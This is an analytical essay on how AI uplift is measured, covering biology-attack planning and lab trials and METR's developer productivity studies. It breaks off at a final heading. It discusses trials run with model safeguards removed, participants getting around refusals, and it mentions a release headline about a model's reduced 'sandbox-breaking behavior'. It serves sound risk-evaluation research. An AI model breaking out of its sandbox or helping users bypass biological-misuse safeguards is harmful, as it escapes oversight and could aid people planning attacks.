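Reported uplift in biology has grown since 2024. In January of that year, two studies found that language models gave no significant help with planning biological attacks, whereas several trials from 2025 and 2026 report large gains. But the later trials also used different tasks and participants, and some removed the models' safeguards, so nobody knows how much of the increase comes from better models.

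### The studies in order

The earliest of these studies, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had small teams play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly higher and teams with the other slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND did not name the models, so readers can't tell how old they were.

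OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students came out the same month, when the model was about ten months old. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but again neither increase was statistically significant.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors in the Opus 4 trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. An extract from Anthropic's account, on the website AI for Less Suffering, reports that participants with Claude scored much higher and had far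 fewer critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make a plan fail. The institute listed no such trial at six other leading developers, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a routine, harmless experiment with bacteria. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. The model was about a year old when the paper came out in December 2025.

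*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the largest gains measured outside the AI companies. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Participants with model access could use several models at once, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic has since run trials with people who have doctorates in biology. Its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) each report a trial on virology protocols. In the result quoted from the Opus 4.5 card, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. In the result quoted from the Mythos Preview card, the mean score was 0.64 with models and 0.37 without. Neither quoted result includes a confidence interval.

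The table lists the studies in the approximate order of their experiments. In every row but the last, the control arm had only the internet. The most recent exercise, on Mythos 5.2, appears to have had no control arm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Study and publication date | Model | Participants | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Two, unnamed | Small teams | In place | No significant difference |
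| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Reduced | Small gains, not significant |
| Los Alamos, December 2025 | ChatGPT o1 | 10 novices | Not stated | 4 of 5 finished with the model, 3 of 5 without |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Removed | Much higher plan scores |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | 57 novices | In place | Accuracy over 17% with models, about 5% without |
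| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Unclear | Score 1.97 times the control arm's |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Unclear | Score 0.64 with models, 0.37 without |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 people in each of two scenarios | Unclear | No control arm |

Sorting the table by publication date would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues published three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, but their participants used models from the first half of 2025. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't say when they ran their experiments, so the Los Alamos pilot's position in the table is a guess based on the model it used.

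The independent studies in the table whose models are known tested models that were about nine months to a year old by publication. All the table's evidence on models released after mid-2025 comes from Anthropic, which chose the tasks and decided what to report.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In the body of the paper, they say this interval is for an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the risk ratio.

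The control arm answered about 5% of questions correctly:

control odds = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with models = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

accuracy with models = 0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%

This fits the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues give. Accuracy therefore rose about 3.5-fold, and the interval, converted in the same way, is 2.4 to 5.3. The uplift is still large, but comparing 4.16 with a risk ratio from another trial would exaggerate the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats 4.16 as a ratio of accuracy.

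The result also depends largely on ten of the 57 participants. These ten, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the questions in six of the eight task sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, which lets researchers compare each person's performance in the two conditions but isn't random assignment. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

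Zhang and colleagues give no calendar dates for the experiments either, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through, on 22 May 2025, and the team made it available at once. Opus 4 was 280 days old when the study appeared on 26 February 2026, but only 11% of participants used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the largest share of the messages, about a third, and o3 was 316 days old at publication.

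### Novices with models, and models alone

On most of the question sets, the models did better without the novices.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
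| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The o3 score comes from the test's original publication, and the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues. On molecular biology, novices with models scored about half as well as the models alone. They also scored below experts without a model, who reached 32.5%.

This may be partly because novices rejected good advice. About 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell that an answer is correct may replace it with a wrong one.

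Zhang and colleagues take the last row as a sign that people and models working together do especially well on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin. Each of 18 questions was attempted by only one person, and the team stopped early because a few participants had found some of the questions online. Participants also had up to four hours and access to the internet.

The gap between novices and models matters for any trend in uplift. Suppose a new model alone scores 20 points higher than the old one. If novices adopt half of its extra correct answers, measured uplift rises by 10 points. If the new model is more persuasive or clearer, uplift could rise by more. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the scores of models working alone.

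Those scores have risen. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a virology score of 57.4% for Mythos Preview, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human trials don't show as clear a trend.

### The same models on different tasks

Results vary more within a single study than across the whole series. Zhang and colleagues used roughly the same set of models for every task. Access to the models raised the average score on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1% to 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio was 4.0 on questions about work with human pathogens and 4.7 on one coding task. On a long virology design task, people with models scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for people without them, a ratio of 0.92 that was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

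The last result may come from the set-up. The team gave everybody in the long task the paper containing the key method, so the control arm already had what a model might have found for them. The participants' instructions also left out a required section, so the researchers had to mark one part of the task on fewer criteria. If a developer had run only this task in 2025 and only the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026, uplift would have appeared to rise from nothing to more than fivefold, even if the models were the same.

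Comparing studies from the same period also shows that the increase in reported uplift since 2024 can't be a trend in "biological uplift" as one quantity. Participants in the Active Site trial used many of the same models in a laboratory that summer and showed no significant uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work. That seems right, although the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring.

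Most studies in the table measured planning or question answering, and only the Los Alamos pilot tested laboratory work. It had ten participants, too few to show whether wet-lab uplift has changed since.

### Expertise and time

The participants changed too. In OpenAI's trial, the experts seemed to gain more from GPT-4 than the students did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers a reason: trained users can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. If that's correct, Anthropic's move from contractors to biologists with doctorates could have raised measured uplift without any improvement in the model.

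Expertise can also lower measured uplift, because experts have less to gain. If a model adds 0.2 to every score, a novice who goes from 0.2 to 0.4 improves by 100%, while an expert who goes from 0.5 to 0.7 improves by 40%.

Training doesn't protect people from bad advice either. In Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those who used models did slightly, but not significantly, worse than those who didn't, partly because the models gave them false information.

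Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for some of Zhang and colleagues' questions to two days for Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, and longer sessions can increase the measured uplift. On most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, the scores of novices with models improved as they worked, while the control arm's scores hardly changed. Stopping everyone after half an hour would have shown less uplift from the same models.

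### How scoring changes the answer

The Los Alamos pilot shows how much results can depend on which outcome researchers measure. Participants had two attempts at a three-day experiment, and the team then tested the samples for the intended product.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT o1 | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
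| Product confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

With five people in each arm, this trial is too small to give a reliable estimate of uplift. Its results could be reported as a tripling or as an improvement of a third, and a rough 95% interval for the threefold ratio runs from 0.45 to 20. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but don't claim to have shown it. Their staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the two arms' results more similar. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the arms well, since most people in the control arm eventually completed it.

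Scoring causes a different problem in Anthropic's virology trials. The Mythos Preview arm scored 0.64 and the control arm 0.37, a ratio of 1.73, compared with 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that uplift fell as the models improved.

The lower uplift ratio for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the newer model helps people less. If the control arm in the Opus 4.5 trial had also scored 0.37, people with that model would have scored 0.73, well above the 0.64 with Mythos Preview. It's more likely that the control arm in the earlier trial scored lower, or that the scoring or the participants differed. The ratio is also limited when the maximum score is 1. With a control score of 0.37, it can't exceed 2.7, and a higher control score lowers that limit. Reports of such trials need to give both arms' scores, because the ratio can fall even when people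 with the model score higher.

### Safeguards

In the two studies from January 2024, RAND's teams used public versions of the models and were hindered by refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its Opus 4 trial. Differences in refusals could therefore explain some of the gap between RAND's null result and the later gains.

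Refusals don't always prevent uplift. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. They write in the abstract that participants reported little difficulty, which is a stronger claim. Language models produced the figure by coding participants' written comments, so anyone who never mentioned the subject was counted as having no difficulty. The coding was also unreliable, because it recorded model refusals for 22.1% of the control arm, who weren't supposed to use a model, and for 24.7% of the people who had one.

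Refusals also affected the comparison with models alone. In the long virology task, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and the team scored each refusal as zero. A low average on that task is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked the relevant knowledge.

A trial that uses the public version of a new model may now test an older one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is widely available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards but requires organisations to apply for access. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked requests instead. Participants could therefore believe they were using Fable 5.2 while Opus 5 wrote many of their answers.

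The safeguards change between versions. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If two successive trials used the public product, the second could find more uplift mainly because the model answered more questions. Measuring capability requires access to the unrestricted model, and measuring what the public can do requires the product as sold, so a series of trials that switches between them doesn't measure either one consistently.

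### Comparing an older and a newer model directly

To isolate what a newer model adds, researchers need to randomly assign similar people to the older or newer model, at the same time and with the same tasks and graders. Several of these studies included more than one model, but none cleanly compares generations.

RAND tested two models together but did not name them. Anthropic's first Claude 4 trial found that people did especially well with Opus 4, the larger of two models released on the same day. This suggests that a stronger model can help people more, but it doesn't show whether newer generations do.

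Opus 4 became available in the middle of Zhang and colleagues' study, and their analysis found that it made no significant difference. But participants chose their own models and few used Opus 4, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

The Los Alamos team changed models during its preparations. Volunteers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 with the "deep research" mode seemed to solve this, though some participants complained that its answers were so detailed they slowed the work down. The team made these observations without a controlled comparison, and a change from video to text may have mattered as much as the change of model.

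Anthropic's virology trials come closest to a series of measurements across models. *RSP Evaluations* gives the average number of critical failures in protocols written with each of three models.

| Model | Released | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4.3 |

Participants averaged 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6, more than with the model it replaced, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, fewer than with either earlier model. Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is plausible, since Mythos Preview also scored higher when tested without participants. But the averages are reported without confidence intervals, and they don't establish that participants were randomly assigned to models.

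In a small trial, such a difference could be due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that nine people had used each model, about as many as in each group of the Opus 4 trial, and that the number of failures had a standard deviation of 3. The 95% interval for the difference of 2.3 would run from about −0.7 to 5.3, so the trial could not rule out that the newer model made no difference. With 40 people per model, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 3.6.

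Anthropic has also changed the trials that accompany the virology one. The Opus 4.6 system card adds a trial on creative biology, and the Mythos Preview card has one on a catastrophic scenario, in which graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, attributes part of the shift to the fact that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training. Anthropic therefore now concentrates on whether its models can replace or speed up experts. That is a reasonable use of a limited testing budget, but it leaves no continuing series of trials on novices.

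In the exercise on Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants, including 13 of the 16 who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2.

These figures are based on graders' opinions about what would have happened without the model, rather than on a control arm. The estimate could rise because the model helped people do better work or because it helped them write more, since a longer report takes longer to reproduce whatever its quality. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could check the graders' estimate by timing experts on the same task without the model. Including a group with Opus 5.5 would also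 provide the missing comparison between an older and a newer model.

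## What happens when tools and users change while uplift is being measured?

The biology studies offer no clean comparison between generations of models. METR tried to make one for software by repeating a trial with the same design and some of the same people. The attempt largely failed, for reasons likely to affect other uplift studies too.

Software matters here because writing code is a large part of AI research. If models speed up that research, stronger models arrive sooner and speed it up further, leaving less time to check that each one is safe. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the line Anthropic has set for itself, which is when its models let it make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. Anthropic said in August 2026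 that it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers from February to June 2025. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects were mature and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

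Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Randomizing tasks instead of people meant that every developer worked under both conditions. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, but they could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI.

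Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that a model had little to add. Another was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and often had to clean up those they accepted. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

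Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for less than five months when the paper appeared in July 2025, so this result was fairly current. METR described it as a snapshot of early-2025 capabilities in an announcement quoted in the blog post *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025). METR planned to keep using the same method to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research.

### The follow-up and its minus signs

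METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original study. By then, many programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February 2026.

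Both trials report the percentage change in the time a task takes:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative number means that developers finished sooner with AI.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Time with AI for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
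| 10 returning | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| 47 new | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

METR's follow-up estimated that the original group worked faster with AI, but its wording, "a speedup of -18%", sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The reviewers most likely misread −18% as a slowdown almost the same size as the original one.

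Neither result from the follow-up is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero. The change between the trials is harder to explain by chance. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, from 1.19 for the original group to 0.82 for the returning developers. If the published intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. The estimates aren't fully independent, because the same ten people contributed to both. The six who didn't return may also have differed from the rest.

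Even if the change is real, better models may not be its only cause, because developers also switched to agents, gained practice and chose different tasks between the trials. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The February report is more cautious, saying that developers likely gain more from AI now than in early 2025 but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

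### Why METR distrusts the figures

In early 2025, developers had little reason to hold tasks back. One participant, writing on domenic.me, saw the trial as a chance to work through a backlog of bug reports and missing tests, and submitted 19 items. But Becker and colleagues mention an early sign of trouble, a developer who said afterwards that they probably wouldn't take part again because they didn't want to lose access to AI for half of their work.

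More developers refused to take part in METR's follow-up trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, so the trial lacked many of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

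Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six to 95 minutes and the other four to 40.

| Tasks submitted | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 minutes | 73 minutes | −27% |
| The six ordinary tasks and two of the others | 100 minutes | 81 minutes | −19% |
| Only the six ordinary tasks | 100 minutes | 95 minutes | −5% |

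The coin flip is fair in every row, and each result is correct for the tasks that the developer submitted, but those tasks differ from row to row. Recruiting ten times as many developers who behaved the same way would make the −5% estimate more precise without moving it any closer to −27%. The same arithmetic applies to people who refuse to join.

The bias can also make progress look like decline. Suppose an older model had cut those four tasks only to 70 minutes, and the developer had been willing to submit all ten. The trial would have measured −15%. A newer model then cuts the four tasks to 10 minutes, so the true change is −39%, but the developer is no longer willing to do them by hand and withholds them. The new trial measures −5%, so the measured benefit shrinks by two-thirds even though the true benefit has more than doubled.

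Withheld tasks are missing from both conditions, so they affect external validity. The follow-up also had an internal validity problem because some developers submitted a task, learned that they couldn't use AI on it, and never finished it. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, working without AI will look faster than it is. METR's analysis adjusts for how long each developer expected the task to take without AI. This helps when developers drop tasks they knew would be long, but not when they drop tasks that turned out harder than expected.

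Agents made the timing less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If an agent works for 40 minutes and the developer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the task could be recorded as taking 20 minutes or 60. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

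METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much time AI saved these developers, though it notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The evidence for an underestimate seems strong, since developers said they withheld tasks for exactly the reason that would cause one. The size of the underestimate is unknown because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

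### An independent reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate from METR's published data how much selection might matter. TFD found a reduction in task time of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This supports METR's suspicion, because AI does seem to have helped more on the tasks that developers were most tempted to withhold.

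TFD then assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The developer who gained most had an estimated saving of 25%. Combining that figure with the overall estimate, and adding a little for the missing tasks, gives a saving of about 20%.

TFD presents this as a rough illustration, not a correction, and it could be wrong in either direction. Half is probably too high for the share of tasks that are missing, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference. On the other hand, the time savings on the missing tasks may lie far outside the observed range. If a developer withheld a task that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI, no average of the submitted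 tasks would reflect that 90% saving.

### What METR did next

METR's February report lists several ways to change the design, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to go without AI. Giving developers a fixed task would stop them from choosing what to submit, but they would no longer be doing their own work, which was the trial's main attraction. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

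METR's estimates since then come from other methods, most of which don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) had tried one of these methods on its own staff a week before the February report. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions from seven employees and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. By this measure, AI sped up the tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The employee with the largest time saving also ran the most agents at once, which suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time miss part of the benefit.

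METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use AI, and the model's time estimates were usually longer than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. Some of the work wouldn't have existed without AI. In a check of one employee's output, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

This kind of work complicates the idea of uplift. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer writes eight in the same four hours.

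time saving on the old tasks: 8 hours / 6 hours = 1.33

time saving on the new tasks: 12 hours / 8 hours = 1.5

Under simple assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between these ratios. If AI makes some tasks extremely quick, the ratios move far apart, because people start doing things that were never worth their time before. This affects how to count the tasks missing from the follow-up. Leaving out a 20-hour task that AI does in two hours makes the trial understate the time saved. But if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on it, counting it as a tenfold gain would exaggerate what AI contributed.

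In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. In retrospect, respondents estimated their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That month fell in the middle of the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown among developers who believed they were working faster. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their recollections may be accurate, but recollections can't replace a measurement. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

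METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) started from output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 before applying the formula lowers the gain to about 2.1. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

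METR had access to much better data inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, relying more on the scores of successive models before and after October 2025 than on the polls.

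That comparison needs no volunteers, because the control is the company's own past. But anything else that changed after October 2025 is also a possible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, but it had to rely on judgment to assess AI's role, without the random assignment a trial would have used. A study that follows individual workers has a similar weakness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the same developers at one company for 28 months, starting before most of them used AI, and measures their AI use from software records instead of their memories. During that time the models improved, the developers gained experience and the company ordered everyone to use AI, so it is hard to separate the effects of these changes using the records.

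### When the control condition changes

In other fields, too, measured uplift can move even if the model stays the same.

Users may become more skilled. Kwa attributes part of the early-2025 slowdown to inexperience with AI. Becker and colleagues found little support for this explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. But learning may take longer, and using agents takes different skills. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but agents for only seven.

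People may also get worse at working without AI. One developer in the follow-up compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose a task takes 80 minutes with AI in both years, but the time without AI rises from 100 minutes to 120 as the developer gets out of practice. The measured change goes from −20% to −33%, although the developer is no faster with AI than before. This bias exaggerates uplift, while withheld tasks make it look smaller. If a trial has both biases, researchers can't tell from it how far they cancel out.

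The internet available to the control arm also changes. If 20% of participants in a laboratory trial succeed with a model and 10% succeed with search results that contain no AI, the risk ratio is 2. If search engines then add AI summaries that raise the control arm's success to 15%, the ratio falls to 1.3, even though the model and the participants' skill are the same. Both ratios are valid, but the higher one estimates what people gain compared with having no AI, while the lower one estimates what the model adds to help they would get anyway. The same share of participants succeed with the model in both cases, so the drop is not evidence that models have become less dangerous.

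The Active Site trial largely avoided this problem by blocking AI summaries. Its novices also had less to give up than METR's programmers, because they were not used to doing laboratory work with AI. As more students learn with chatbots, those who agree to go eight weeks without one will probably be less typical of beginners and less likely to keep to the agreement.

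## What can results from an older model show about a newer one?

Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, and METR's experience suggests that repeating trials gets harder as people come to depend on AI. People deciding how to protect a new model therefore have to rely on results from older ones. How much an older result can show about a new model depends mostly on whether it was positive or null.

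### The inference

Write p₀ for the control arm's success rate, p(old) for the rate with the older model and p(new) for the rate with the newer one. The usual assumption is that a newer model helps at least as much as an older one:

p(new) ≥ p(old), for the same people, task and control arm

Dividing both sides by p₀ gives the same statement for risk ratios. If the older model had a ratio of 2, the newer one has a ratio of at least 2, so a finding of uplift also holds for the newer model. If the older model had a ratio of exactly 1, the newer one's ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1/p₀, the ratio if everybody succeeded, so a finding of no uplift may not hold for the newer model.

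Trials give intervals rather than exact ratios, and only the lower end of an interval still applies to a newer model. For finishing all three core tasks in the Active Site trial, the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Under the assumption, 0.24 remains a lower limit for a 2026 model, but 2.62 is no longer an upper limit. The only remaining upper limit is 1 / 0.066, or about 15, which is too high to be useful. The interval for accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, roughly 2.4 to 5.3, remains more useful because a ratio of at least 2.4 is still informative.

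A finding that a model makes people worse at something goes out of date as easily as a null result. METR found that programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but that result doesn't limit how much later models might help the same programmers.

The same assumption also supports inferences from newer models to older ones. If a large trial showed that the best model of 2026 gave novices no help, the weaker models of 2025 presumably gave them none either. A null result is therefore most informative when it comes from the strongest model available, but slow trials rarely test that model.

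### Where the assumption fails

Release dates are an unreliable guide to how much a model can help with a dangerous task. Claude Opus 5 matches or beats Anthropic's larger Mythos 5 on some evaluations, but Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that it is weaker than Mythos 5 on cyber attack and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability. It is safer to assume that a newer model can help at least as much as an older one if "newer" means "at least as capable on this kind of task". Even then, the assumption can fail with real users, as when participants in Anthropic's virology trials made more critical errors with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced.

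Safeguards can reverse the inequality without any loss of capability. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 20% with an older, unrestricted model, and 30% with a newer model that answers everything. The developer then sells the newer model with a filter that leaves three-quarters of the novices with no useful help, so that they do only as well as the control arm:

success rate = 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

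The risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, although anyone who gets round the filter gains more than before. A positive result from an unrestricted model therefore still applies to what newer models could do, but not necessarily to what the public can get from them. A null result with safeguards switched on is weak evidence about capability, even for the model tested.

A better-informed control arm can also cancel a newer model's advantage, as when search engines add AI summaries.

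An easy task can't separate a good model from a far better one, because most of the control arm succeeds without a model and the ratio can't rise much above 1. In the Active Site trial's warm-up, 78% of the control arm passed, so even a model that made every participant succeed would have produced a ratio of only 1 / 0.78, or 1.28.

We can infer with some confidence that an effect found with an older model will have the same direction with a newer one, provided that the task is of the same kind and the newer model is unrestricted and at least as capable. Zhang and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect that 2026 models help novices with biology questions at a computer, but not to expect the same multiple.

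### Old null results and imprecise ones

People often dismiss a null result because the model is old, when the trial was too small to show much even about that model. The model's age and the trial's size are separate problems. For example, in two hypothetical trials of the same 2025 model, 10% of each arm succeeded.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 50 | 1,000 |
| Successes per arm | 5 | 100 |
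| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.0 (0.31 to 3.24) | 1.0 (0.77 to 1.30) |
| Could the 2025 model have doubled success? | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Could a 2026 model double it? | Yes | Yes |

The intervals come from the same approximation as in the first section. The large trial answers the question for the 2025 model, and its only weakness is that it tested an older model. Repeating it with a 2026 model would almost certainly detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. Repeating the small trial would detect the same doubling only about three times in ten, so the most likely outcome is a second null result, which readers could mistake for confirmation that nothing had changed.

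The Active Site trial tested models that are now old, and the interval for its primary outcome did not rule out a doubling even with those models. Repeating the trial with a newer model would fix the problem of age but would not narrow the interval.

### Which frontier matters

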